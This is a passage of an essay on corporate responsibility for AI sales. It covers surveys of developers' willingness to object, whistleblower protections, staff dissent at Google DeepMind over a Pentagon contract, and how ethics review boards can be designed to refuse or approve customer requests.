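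Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can have intentions and is therefore a moral agent. In his account, a company has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of positions and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's own. When employees decide something through this structure and in line with company policy, the company acts for its own reasons, which may differ from those of everyone involved. One director might support a sale to please the chief executive and another to raise the share price before retiring, while the company sells because its policy is to expand in that market.

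List and Pettit reach a similar conclusion from the discursive dilemma. In *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that a group can't always adopt its members' majority view on every question and stay consistent, so it must sometimes hold a view that most of them reject. In the police case, only one of the three reviewers shares the company's judgement that the sale should go ahead. List and Pettit hold that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes. A well-organised company can meet all three conditions.

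They also argue, on practical grounds, that if only individuals could be responsible, people could set up organisations that do harm that nobody answers for. Pettit's example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Belgium in 1987, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the manslaughter trial that followed ended without a conviction.

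Manuel Velasquez rejected French's view in *Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do* (1983). He argued that someone is morally responsible for an act only if they intended it and brought it about through their own bodily movements. A company has no body except those of the people who work for it, so those people are responsible. He also warned that people who blame the company may stop looking for the individuals behind the act.

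The main question is whether a company's procedures can produce a judgement of its own or only combine the judgements of the people involved. The discursive dilemma gives List and Pettit a good argument that a group's view can differ from its members' views, but it doesn't prove that the group is a moral agent. Velasquez could reply that the reviewers are responsible both for agreeing to follow a rule and for what they did under it.

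Holding a company responsible doesn't excuse its members. List and Pettit hold that individuals still answer for what they contributed, whether they designed the procedure, voted under it or carried out the result. Blaming the company needn't reduce anyone else's blame, because there is no fixed amount to divide. An engineer who builds the roadside system expecting wrongful stops can't clear herself by pointing out that the company decided to sell it. In practice, though, Velasquez's warning is reasonable. The Zurich students punished A much less once they could blame B, and the public might similarly blame executives less once it can blame a company.

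The dispute matters most after everyone who approved the sale has left the company. Velasquez could accept a law that makes the company compensate the detained drivers, but he would have trouble explaining why it owes them an apology. List and Pettit can say that the company itself wronged the drivers and still exists.

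## Whether staff report conflicts and what it costs them

Named owners, written reasons and fixed voting rules help only after somebody has raised a concern. It is hard to measure how often employees do so, because those who notice a problem and keep quiet leave no record. Researchers have mostly asked developers what they would do in an imagined case, where they may overstate their willingness to object, or interviewed only people who did object.

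### The 74% figure

In February 2026, IT Brew, a trade news site, reported that almost three-quarters of software developers would build a feature that restricts certain freedoms. The figure comes from a survey in *A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025). The polling firm RIWI collected 421 complete responses by smartphone in mid-2024 from developers in Silicon Valley and the rest of the Bay Area. About 60% of respondents worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees, about 78% were men, and the median age was around 30.

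The survey asked respondents what they would do if they "felt pressure to restrict certain human freedoms or liberties" in their work, giving the example of a request for a security feature that "could be used to surveil citizens". 74% said they would still implement it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. IT Brew's example was a feature that "surveils citizens", which is worse than one that only could be used that way. Many ordinary security features could be used for surveillance, so some of the 74% may have had something fairly harmless in mind.

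A good number of the 74% who would build the feature presumably meant to object first. Even among staff at social media and advertising companies, who chose "I would do it without significant objection" at a higher rate than other groups, only just over half gave that answer. An escalation policy could still work with those who would object, since somebody would hear their concern. The 26% combines people who would refuse with people who would escalate, and a company would want to count them separately.

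Miklian and Hoelscher call their results exploratory, because the sample doesn't represent all developers and respondents may have given answers that made them look good. Such answers would make the 26% figure too high. They also asked whether an employer had ever put this kind of pressure on respondents, which would be more useful to know, but they give no separate figure for it. Their closest finding on real experience is that over half of respondents had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

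An older survey, Swiss Made Software's *ethics & technology trends* from 2020, had more encouraging results. In it, 63% of participants said they would refuse morally questionable work, and about 51% said they would raise their concerns inside the company. But it is easy for participants to say they would refuse "morally questionable" work when they decide for themselves what counts. The Bay Area question described a request and added some pressure to comply. The gap between 63% and 26% may come from the wording, the country or the year, so it does not show that developers have become less conscientious.

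In 2018, the programming site Stack Overflow asked developers whether they would report unethical code. According to Verbeek-Mast's *The Reasonable Developer*, 46.6% said it depends, 35.7% would report it only within the company, 13.1% would do so publicly, and 4.6% would not report it. When asked who is most responsible for such code, 57.5% named upper management and 19.7% named the developer who wrote it. Developers who think management is responsible have a reason to tell management about a problem, but also a reason to feel excused after building what it asked for.

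Even if developers reported every concern they had, a company would hear a skewed set of concerns. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) found that AI developers' values differ significantly from those of the wider public. A team might report every military request but overlook a welfare agency's request that people on low incomes would find much more alarming.

### What happened to people who objected

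In the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out, Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software practitioners and interviewed 21 of them for *It's about power* (2023), the best-known study of engineers who had ethical concerns. They asked an open question about any ethical concerns respondents had with a system they had been asked to work on. Military uses came up most often (17 people), followed by privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11). The respondents had volunteered because they had concerns, so these numbers can't show how common such concerns are.

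The study is more informative about which concerns get resolved. Widder and colleagues sorted them by how much of the employer's business each one called into question:

- A bug. One engineer noticed an error in safety simulations for lifting cranes. After several high-profile accidents everybody was nervous, so the company investigated at once and found a data entry mistake.
- A feature. A manager wanted an app to show where workers were at all times, although most of them had installed it on their own phones.
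- A whole product. A contractor had to build a model that would find people likely to take on debts they couldn't sustain, so that a client could sell them high-interest loans.
- The business itself. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining, because "you're actually asking to shut down the business".

Concerns that questioned the employer's entrenched goals were harder to resolve. Most conflicting requests probably belong in this harder group, since the customer is offering money for what the employee objects to. We may therefore learn little about how an escalation channel would handle a police contract from seeing it handle bugs well.

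Money worries, insecure immigration status, workplace culture and the company's incentives also limited what some respondents felt able to do. Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, told IT Brew that some developers fear they couldn't find another job, while others earn so much that they will look away from a lot of things. He advised people with doubts to find colleagues who share them, so as not to look like a "complainer".

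Specialists in AI ethics also have difficulty raising problems, even though it is their job. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them current or former members of responsible AI teams. Their colleagues were usually friendly, and one interviewee remembered people saying "I'm happy to help you", but difficulties arose when the advice might delay a product. Everybody notices a missed launch date, while preventing a harm is hard to measure and doesn't earn anyone a bonus. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on, so a specialist who had spent months winning over one manager might have to start again with the next.

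Without formal authority, these specialists had to persuade people, and they took the personal risk of speaking up. Ali and colleagues found this especially damaging for workers from marginalised backgrounds. It is still uncertain how far a person's background affects such choices more generally, and Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, describe the question as underexplored. The difficulty of recruiting for the 2023 study may also reflect the risk of speaking up. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, many of whom declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who agreed did not want to be recorded.

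*RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025), a newer study, found much the same. The researchers interviewed 22 people who champion responsible AI at work, 16 of them at a single company. The paper doesn't name the company, but two of the authors work there, and both give Microsoft as their affiliation. Only eight of the 22 had this work in their job descriptions. Six trained or advised product teams as volunteers, much as Microsoft's Champs do, and the other eight spoke up when an issue arose. The researchers describe the work as often unpaid and unrecognised, with an emotional toll.

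Duran and colleagues relate this to the "moral-mum effect", a term from earlier research for people's reluctance to voice moral objections at work. It is normal to tell a colleague that a plan is inefficient, but calling it unethical sounds like an accusation, and junior staff take a greater risk in saying so. They also cite research that found people dissent more readily when leaders themselves talk about ethics.

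The study identifies 14 tactics the advocates used to get around the problem, such as using numbers and tying a concern to business goals. These tactics probably get more concerns heard, but they can also change the concern. If an engineer who worries about wrongful arrests tells her director that the company risks bad publicity, the director may hire a publicist and do nothing about the arrests.

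### Microsoft's reporting channel

In November 2025 Microsoft gave its staff a new way to report concerns about how people develop and use its technology. Employees could already report misconduct, legal worries and security problems through the company's "Integrity Portal". Brad Smith told them in a memo, which GeekWire published in full, that the portal now had a section called "Trusted Technology Review". They could report anonymously, and the company's usual rule against retaliation would apply. Smith also promised to strengthen the review Microsoft conducts before signing contracts that pose human rights risks.

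The memo followed months of protest over the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud, and an investigation that Microsoft opened because of a news story. A company would much rather learn of such uses from its own employees. Staff use the sensitive-use process mainly to report what a customer or product team is planning, so it couldn't easily have produced such a report. The new channel also covers what is already happening.

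The channel is narrower than the word "concerns" suggests, because Smith asked for information about practices "that you believe may violate the company's policies". Those policies go further than the law, so an employee can report a lawful use that breaks them. But the channel, like the sensitive-use process, is of little use to someone who objects to the policies themselves.

Anonymity also protects people less than it seems to. If four engineers know what a customer is doing, their manager can guess which of them reported it. Anonymous reports are harder to investigate too, unless reviewers can ask the sender questions. The memo says Microsoft will "follow up to address this information", but it sets no deadline and doesn't promise to tell the employee what the company decided. An employee who hears nothing for three months can't tell whether the reviewers dismissed her report, are still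 working on it or never read it.

### What whistleblower law covers

Whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking, so they offer little protection to employees who report legal requests. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law, and those who refuse to take part in one. It does not protect an employee who merely thinks the law is too weak.

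California's AI safety law of 2025, SB 53, goes a little further. It protects certain safety staff at developers of the most heavily trained models if they warn of a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", even if the danger breaks no other law. The largest of these developers must also give such staff an anonymous internal channel and send them monthly updates on their reports, which is more than Microsoft's memo offers. But a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in one incident, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. It therefore doesn't cover a salesperson's objection to face recognition in patrol cars or a researcher's objection to a lawful Pentagon contract.

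The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety and data protection. Its definition of a breach includes acts that "defeat the object or the purpose" of the rules. An employee who reports a customer for using a loophole to get around a privacy law might therefore be protected, but one who only thinks the law should be stricter would not. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the act, which doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

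British law, which governs DeepMind's London office, is more promising for an objector. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can be protected for reporting a danger to somebody's health or safety, whether or not the danger is illegal. An employee could argue that this covers danger to people whom a customer's army might kill. Reporting to her employer would be safest, since the act sets stricter conditions for wider disclosures.

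A former Google engineer is bringing a claim against the company under British law. According to a May 2026 news report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026), he handed out flyers at DeepMind's London offices asking colleagues "Is your paycheck worth this?" and emailed them about Google's decision to drop its pledge on weapons and surveillance. He argues that this made him a whistleblower. He also says Google discriminated against him for believing that nobody should be complicit in war crimes, a separate argument that would protect the belief behind his objection regardless of what he disclosed. He says the company laid him off after wrongly concluding that he had resigned. Google DeepMind disputed his account, the Centre notes.

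### Alex Turner's attempt to stop a contract

Alex Turner, the research scientist who left DeepMind over the Pentagon deal, has described in unusual detail how he tried to raise a concern with Google's top leadership. This is one person's account, published after he left, and he is openly disappointed in several of the people he writes about.

Turner first raised concerns about a different customer, the US Department of Homeland Security. In January 2026, after the department's officers had killed at least two people, he learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies within it. On 9 February he messaged Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had publicly criticised the immigration agency. Dean suggested that he email three chief executives, Sundar Pichai of Google, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Thomas Kurian of Google Cloud. Turner emailed all three, and none replied.

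Later that month the Pentagon threatened Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on military use, and Turner began trying to prevent a similar deal at Google. He posted a message in DeepMind's discussion channel urging the company to hold firm, and more than 125 colleagues reacted with a heart. He understood that Google disapproved of organising in its large channels, so he wrote privately to those who had reacted. Within a day or two about 250 people had signed a petition.

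The petition was addressed to Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. Turner reasoned that Google could withstand losing a hundred engineers but not losing Dean. Dean joined a court brief supporting Anthropic, along with 18 signers from DeepMind, eight of whom Turner says he recruited. The New York Times later reported that the brief had made some officials warier of relying on Google. If so, the campaign may have had some effect on the negotiations, though Google's withdrawal from Project Maven also worried those officials.

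Senior managers at the company kept telling Turner not to worry, because the leadership shared his concerns and wouldn't sign. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought the leadership would sign, but as far as he could tell, it convinced none of the managers.

Turner also used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal. It contained limits that Google could put into a contract and a plan for a review body under the chief scientist. Experts in military and surveillance law commented on the draft. At a lunch on 17 March, he suggested that Dean lead the body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April, Turner sent the proposal directly to Hassabis.

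Hassabis did answer, telling Turner to have two senior members of the policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner sent it to them and heard nothing. When he reminded them, one referred him to members of their own team, who seemed enthusiastic but said a reply would take months. Turner pointed out that the Pentagon had set a deadline in July and asked for a decision, even if it was that Hassabis needn't look at the proposal again. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. By his account, nobody replied. News of the deal broke on 27 April, and Turner learned of it late that night from a group chat.

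In this account, nobody at Google rejected the proposal. The chief executive delegated it, a policy manager passed it on, and the people who finally discussed it with Turner had no power to decide. Each could say the decision was someone else's. If one person had been responsible for deciding by a deadline, they would at least have had to write "no", and Turner could then have challenged the reasons or left a month earlier.

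A kinder reading is possible because Turner was a researcher proposing contract terms outside his field, and he gave the company less than four weeks. Google's lawyers and policy staff may also have been discussing the same issues in negotiations he couldn't see. He accepts that there may have been a legitimate complication he doesn't know about. He also infers from the weak final terms that Dean never threatened to resign, but this is a guess about private conversations. Dean left Google later in the summer. Turner welcomed his departure but notes that nothing public connects it with the deal.

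Google's public statements address staff dissent in general. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that in November a DeepMind spokesperson said of the union campaign that the company had "consistently listened" to employees on both sides and acted in good faith. An official of the Communication Workers Union called the same talks "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Turner reports that, when discussing the contract, Hassabis told staff the company's principles hadn't changed, that it still weighed benefits against harms and that it needed to work with governments.

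Turner was unemployed when he published his account and had turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, a director of security for Android. Others left later, and in October the BBC spoke to several tech workers who had recently resigned from DeepMind or were unhappy there, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

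### Sofia Liguori's resignation

Sofia Liguori, the engineer who worked on electricity grids, tried to persuade her immediate colleagues before she joined any petition. Soon after she returned from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team, which looked for beneficial uses of AI, and asked how they could do such work and "not even talk about Project Nimbus", Google's cloud contract with Israel.

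She told Breese that she then asked to discuss Nimbus at a team meeting and a senior manager refused. When she posted news articles about the contract in internal channels, those containing the word "genocide" were removed for breaking a rule against "aggressive language". The word was the substance of her complaint, and several of the articles' writers would have had no milder word for what they were describing, though an employer can reasonably want civil discussion. Turner's post, which talked about killing and autonomous weapons, stayed up long enough to collect its 125 hearts. Two cases can't establish how Google moderates its channels, but they suggest that it is easier to raise a concern about a contract in some terms than in others.

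Liguori also signed the letter against the Pentagon deal. She said she had believed in "infighting from the inside" until the mental toll became too great. In her resignation letter, which Biddle quotes, she went beyond military work and wrote that she no longer believed DeepMind's technology would have "a net positive impact on society". A year earlier she had been asking for an item on a meeting's agenda, but by the time she resigned, a concession on one contract might not have kept her.

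### The clause against criticism

Liguori had expected that Google might fire her, but she was more afraid that it would sue her, because her contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life. A non-disparagement clause like this can stop an employee criticising a company deal that newspapers have already reported, whereas a confidentiality clause stops her revealing what she learned at work.

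In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that DeepMind staff in London were protesting against the clause, which many had signed as a condition of employment. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens joined an internal discussion about it and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*. One employee argued, of staff speaking out, that "often this is the only way that people find out about the harms".

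Google told the Post that it didn't plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It had started leaving the clause out of new contracts but hadn't changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. That week an executive gave UK staff the same assurance about former employees, Breese reports.

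The clause may never have been fully enforceable, because British law voids any part of an agreement that tries to prevent a protected disclosure. But an engineer deciding whether to speak to a journalist can't be sure that a tribunal would count her disclosure as protected, and Google can afford a long lawsuit much more easily than she can. One employee said that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people". Google's assurance reduces that fear for people who leave, but it doesn't release current employees. Later management could also withdraw the assurance, which it couldn't do if Google amended the old contracts.

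OpenAI's terms were harsher. In 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Simon Willison, reported that departing OpenAI employees had to promise never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused could lose shares they had already earned, probably worth millions of dollars, and mentioning the agreement also violated it. OpenAI employees could therefore estimate how much money they would lose by speaking out, which DeepMind employees could only guess.

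Noncompete agreements can also make it harder to leave DeepMind. Some of its staff have contracts that keep them from joining a competitor for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google defends these terms as standard, and companies use them to protect research secrets. They would hardly affect someone who is leaving AI altogether, but a researcher who wants to do the same work for a company with stricter limits on military use may first have to spend up to a year out of a fast-moving field.

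## What a review board needs in order to change a decision

Several people handled Alex Turner's proposal for limits on Google's Pentagon contract, but it never got a decision. A review board can consider proposals like his, but it can also discuss every awkward request and never stop one. An *advisory board* only makes recommendations, while a *binding board* can stop a project itself. Even a binding board can fail if it learns of a deal too late or if its members depend on the people who want the sale.

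### Two requests that boards turned down

Some boards have turned down business their companies wanted. In September 2020, a financial firm asked Google's cloud unit for help deciding whom to lend to. The unit wanted a foothold in credit scoring, which it expected to become a market worth billions of dollars a year. In October, a committee that staff called "Lemonaid" voted against the deal and adopted a policy of skipping all deals about creditworthiness until Google could address the risk of discrimination, Reuters reports.

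Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt face recognition to spot fevers and face coverings. IBM's AI Ethics Board, made up of about 20 department leaders, declined because manual checks would do the job with less intrusion on privacy, since nobody would keep the photos for an AI database.

In both cases, people inside the company decided before anyone had built the system. IBM's refusal was probably the easier one, because its client could get what it needed another way, while a bank that wants to score borrowers with AI has no such alternative.

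Reuters got these accounts from the companies' ethics chiefs, who had an incentive to pick cases that reflected well on them. Neither account mentions a chief executive who wanted the deal. The accounts show that a board can stop a sale when the company's leaders allow it, but someone objecting to a Pentagon contract would need a board that can stop a sale over the leaders' opposition.

### How the two companies' boards work now

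IBM confirms that it has kept its board and renamed it the Responsible Technology Board. Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* describes how IBM handles a case, based on a study by the research firm Gartner. Each business unit has "focal points", employees who are the first contact for ethical concerns. They assess each case, and also consult earlier cases and a list of uses that always need the board's approval. They can deal with low-risk cases directly. Higher-risk cases get a formal assessment and go to the board.

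According to IBM (2024), a Policy Advisory Committee of its most senior leaders oversees the board and helps set the company's tolerance for risk. The board therefore works within limits that the executives have chosen. IBM quotes the board's current co-chairs comparing governance to the brakes on a car, which "give us the ability to drive faster". The comparison is fair if the board sometimes refuses requests, but IBM gives no count of refusals alongside it.

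Google's arrangements have changed more. In 2021 its cloud unit had two committees, and a company-wide council of more than a dozen top executives and engineers sat above them. That council held back new services for reading emotions, partly because facial cues mean different things in different cultures. Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, describes a similar structure. Reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, and a council of senior executives decides cases that might affect several products.

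In April 2024 Google moved some of its responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind, having recently moved others into its Trust and Safety team, according to its *Building for our AI future*. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a forum at DeepMind that approves model releases, and other forums and expert reviews for applications. An "AGI Futures Council" of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations about the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence.

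These forums review launches rather than customers. A launch review can establish that Gemini is safe enough for general release, but it can't settle whether Google should supply it to a particular army. Google Cloud does say that specialised teams assess the risks of early-stage joint development with customers. It is unclear whether Lemonaid still exists, or who could now refuse the credit-scoring deal.

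### Advisory or binding

An advisory board suits anyone who thinks senior leaders should have the last word, but those leaders can ignore its advice. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, think a binding board would probably reduce risks more and be a more credible commitment. They also expect many companies to oppose one because it takes power away from the company, and they note that the law may limit how much power a company can hand over.

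A review board's decisions can be binding through a contract or through authority that executives grant. A company can sign a contract with an outside board that makes the board's decisions legally enforceable, although the worst legal consequence of ignoring one is liability for breaking the contract. A board of employees has no such contract, so it can stop a project only if executives have given it that power, which they can take back.

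Boards with this second kind of power are fairly common in some industries. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science, eight of whom described a board at their organisation.

| Sector | What the board reviews | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Government | Cases selected by risk | Others; the board has no decision power |
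| Technology | Documentation | Others; the board has no decision power |
| Health | Everything | The board, by majority |
| Health | Documentation | The board, unanimously |
| Health | Everything | The board's co-chairs |
| Health | Whatever developers submit | Others; the board has no decision power |
| Finance (two boards) | Everything, in more depth where the risk is higher | The board, by consensus |

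Both finance boards could stop a project, but the board at the one technology company could not. Finance and health organisations already had a strong culture of regulation, and ten of the 17 interviewees said that AI governance works best when it fits into controls an organisation already has. Eight boards are too few to establish a pattern. They also mostly checked algorithms their own organisations built or used, so a hospital that rejected a faulty one, for example, would not be turning away a customer.

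Thirteen interviewees mentioned money, the most common obstacle. Six had trouble enforcing responsibility, and Hadley and colleagues found that this was especially difficult where the board could not stop a project.

One compromise between the two designs, suggested by Schuett and colleagues, is to let a company's directors override the ethics board if they reach the same voting majority. If the ethics board refused a deal unanimously, the directors would have to be unanimous too. An internal board could use a simpler version, in which its refusal stands unless a named executive overrules it in writing. This seems the best arrangement for most companies, because the leaders stay in charge but can't overrule the board by failing to reply.

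### Inside or outside the company

Employees on an internal board know how the company works and whom to ask, but they depend on the company for their salaries, and senior managers can disband the board at any time. Outsiders can oppose a deal without risking their careers, but they know mainly what the company chooses to tell them. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, a campaign group, told Reuters that company committees could be better than any other solution if they became transparent and independent. Galaski didn't think this was realistic and preferred outside oversight.

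In 2019, Google announced an outside board, the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, then shut it down a week later. Employees had petitioned to remove two controversial members, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, had resigned in protest at how Google set up the council. The members were outsiders, but they did not look independent because Google had picked them. Schuett and colleagues recommend that a separate committee with enough time and expertise choose the first members, and that the board then choose their successors.

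Even if the council had survived, its four planned meetings a year would have been badly timed for customer requests. Google got its credit-scoring request in September and refused it in October, so a council that met in August and November would have had no meeting at which to discuss the request before the decision.

Axon, the company that makes Tasers, kept its outside board, the AI and Policing Technologies Ethics Board, for three years. The board had 11 members and two official meetings a year, with other contact in between. Axon paid each member $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting attended. The board effectively ended in June 2022, when nine members resigned after Axon, without consulting the board first, announced plans for a drone armed with a Taser for use in schools.

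Axon did not have to follow the board's advice, so the board's influence depended on the company asking for it while the plan was still easy to change. Once Axon had announced the drone, anyone who advised against it was asking executives to back down in public. A rule requiring Axon to show the board a product before announcing it would have helped, even if the board's advice had stayed optional.

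The members were independent enough to resign and explain why, which is harder for an employee who depends on their salary. But a board can resign together only once. Later that year, Axon set up a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Meta's Oversight Board has much more power. In 2023 it was the only ethics board Schuett and colleagues knew of that could make binding decisions. It can overrule Meta about what stays on Facebook and Instagram. Its budget of $20 million a year comes from a trust that Meta funds several years in advance, which makes it harder for Meta to punish a decision by cutting off the money. However, restoring a deleted post is a small concession for Meta, and a company that accepts such rulings might still refuse to let outsiders cancel a defence contract.

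An internal board is probably more practical for individual requests because it can meet within days and read the draft contract. Outsiders would be more useful on questions that employees may be reluctant to press, such as whether the company should serve a whole class of customers.

### Who sits, and whether sales staff vote

Most AI ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members. Larger boards can include more kinds of expertise but find it harder to reach agreement. Some organisations in the interviews by Hadley and colleagues kept the wider expertise and made agreement easier by assigning each review to three or four members of a large board.

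Members also need time. Five of the eight boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee said it was hard to get timely work from people with other priorities. A company that promises its staff an answer by a certain date should probably make reviewing part of somebody's job.

Google Cloud deliberately mixed ranks on its review committees. According to *Taking care of business with Responsible AI* (Frey, 2020), members ranged from people early in their careers to senior executives, and several had backgrounds in social science, philosophy or ethics. Senior members make it more likely that leaders will listen, and junior members may know more about how a product behaves. But a junior engineer may hesitate to contradict a vice president, so it helps for members to write down their views before they meet.

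The hardest question about board membership is whether to include sales staff. They know the customer, and a board that never hears what a refusal would cost may lose the executives' trust. But sales staff may also earn a commission if the deal goes through. Schuett and colleagues say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain, and warn that such conflicts could matter more on small boards.

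Suppose a board decides by majority vote, and each member is equally likely to approve or reject a deal, independently of the others. The chance of approval is 50%. If a salesperson who always votes yes takes one of the seats, the chance rises to 75% on a board of three and to about 64% on a board of nine.

A salesperson can present the deal, answer questions and leave before the vote. The board then gets the salesperson's knowledge without the most direct conflict of interest, though every employee still has a weaker interest in the company's income. According to IBM, its review board in 2024 included the general manager in charge of data and AI software products. A person in that job knows what the products can do, but should probably not vote on a deal that counts towards their own targets.

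### Who may refer a case

One of the health boards reviewed only what developers asked it to. That takes little work and is probably friendly, but the developers who most need a review may be the least likely to ask for one. Both finance boards reviewed everything, which catches more problems but takes more work. Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) reports more than 500 reviews under the company's AI principles in 2023, over twice as many as the year before. With that many reviews, a large company needs some kind of filter.

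IBM's focal points can close a case before it reaches the board. They work in the business units and understand the products, but they may be reluctant to delay a colleague's project. A list of uses that must go to the board limits their discretion over the most important cases. Under Google's one-page process, any team could ask for advice. A company could extend this right to individuals, so that an engineer whose manager or focal point has closed a case can still take it to the board. Some people would misuse this right, but a reviewer can dismiss a weak report in ten minutes.

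The board also has to hear about a deal early, while refusing is still easy. Frey writes that Google Cloud reviewed deals that involved custom AI "well before they are signed". But a review limited to custom work would miss a customer who put a standard product to a troubling use.

### How much weight to give precedent

Frey describes how Google Cloud's reviewers built up "case law". With the credit-scoring policy, for example, one case settled all similar ones, and the sales team knew what to expect.

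Yet Frey, who has tried to write a checklist of acceptable and unacceptable uses, also says that such a checklist is "not possible". Each case combines a technology, its data and the way someone applies it, and two cases may be similar but are never the same. Reviewers can use these differences to set aside any inconvenient precedent, but if they ignore them, they may refuse a harmless request because it resembles a bad one.

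Recording the facts on which a decision depends helps later reviewers. Lemonaid told the sales team that the unit hoped to build credit-related products someday, once research on unfair bias had advanced enough. A future reviewer can check whether it has. "We don't do credit scoring" would give that reviewer much less to check, and the next person who wanted the revenue might treat it as an old prejudice. A precedent that depends on the state of the technology should also have a review date, and the people who want to reverse it should have to show what has changed.

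### Deadlines and appeals

Review times vary widely. One interviewee in finance told Hadley and colleagues that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant and complex ones took between two weeks and a month. In health care, a full approval could take more than a year. According to Reuters, Microsoft's reviewers spent over two years debating software that imitates a person's voice before they allowed its full release with restrictions.

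A two-year review may be reasonable for a new technology, but a customer with a contract to award won't wait that long. A deadline protects the seller from endless delay and helps the objector get an answer. But reviewers in a hurry may approve something they don't understand, so they should be able to extend the deadline once if they give a reason.

The rule for what happens when a review runs out of time matters more than the number of days allowed. If the sale goes ahead by default, anyone who wants it can get it through by answering the reviewers' questions slowly, but if it stops by default, a reviewer can block it by doing nothing. Stopping is the better default for sensitive requests, because a company can usually reverse a delay more easily than a deployment. It also gives the sales team a reason to supply the facts quickly.

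Voting rules have a similar effect. Suppose seven members of a ten-member board attend a meeting. Four votes are enough if a decision needs a majority of those present, but six are needed if it requires a majority of the whole board. Schuett and colleagues warn that such high requirements can bias a board towards inaction. Absences therefore make a sale more likely to go ahead if the board must vote to stop it, but less likely if the board must vote to approve it.

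Reviewers make mistakes, so both sides need a way to appeal. A sales team that loses a deal will complain to an executive whether or not the policy mentions appeals, but an engineer who loses may not know that the board has decided. A formal appeal gives her the same chance to contest the decision. To keep disputes from dragging on, a company can allow each side one appeal, based only on new facts or a principle that the board overlooked.

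### Publishing the outcomes

IBM says it made the results of its board's reviews available to all employees (IBM, 2023). This lets a salesperson see what the board has refused before promising something similar, and lets an engineer check whether anyone considered her concern. It also exposes inconsistent decisions to the people best able to notice them.

Publishing outside the company is harder. Frey writes that Google's privacy commitments kept it from being open about every decision, and she thought it was enough for people to understand how the company decides. Customers have a fair claim to confidentiality, and some would stop asking difficult questions if the answers might reach a newspaper. But an outsider who knows only the procedure can't tell whether it ever changes anything. Publication may also be an advisory board's main source of power, since executives who ignore public advice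 have to explain themselves.

A company could publish its reasons without naming the customer, perhaps a year later. This wouldn't work in every case, because there may be only one army that could have asked for a particular system.

Even people who work with review boards find it hard to say whether the boards succeed. Some organisations in Hadley and colleagues' interviews measured success by counting reviews or approvals, and one by the absence of public failures, but nobody interviewed could give a clear threshold for good performance. Interviewees worried that responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs because they couldn't show results. The arguments for particular board designs therefore rest mostly on reasoning and a few well-known failures, and hardly anyone has compared the decisions that different boards make.

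### What a small company can do

A review board may be impractical for a small company. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI*, checked their findings with four industry experts, including the technology chief of a seven-person health care firm. He thought that a review board was more feasible in larger organisations and that developing a culture of ethics would be easier. One of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed rejected the idea of a board because their organisation was small.

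These are only two people, but their practical point is hard to dispute. Still, culture is a weak safeguard if the founder wants the contract and one customer pays half the salaries. Before a customer asks, a small company can at least write down what it won't do, when refusing loses it no money.

A company can also name one person to decide. Interviewees whose organisations had such a person valued the speed and clear responsibility, while others worried about conflicts of interest, narrow knowledge and what happens when that person leaves. Giving a second person the right to pause a deal for a week would reduce some of these risks. At a seven-person firm, this might be an engineer with no financial stake in the sale.

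Outside advice can supply knowledge the firm lacks. In the survey by Murali Rani and colleagues, around 30% of 51 respondents said they never worked with experts from fields such as law or ethics on AI projects, and about 4% always did. Northeastern University launched a board of more than 40 researchers and practitioners to advise other organisations, according to Campus Technology's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance* (2022). Several small suppliers could split the cost of an outside board. They would have to trust it with their customers' plans, which may be difficult if they compete for the same contracts.

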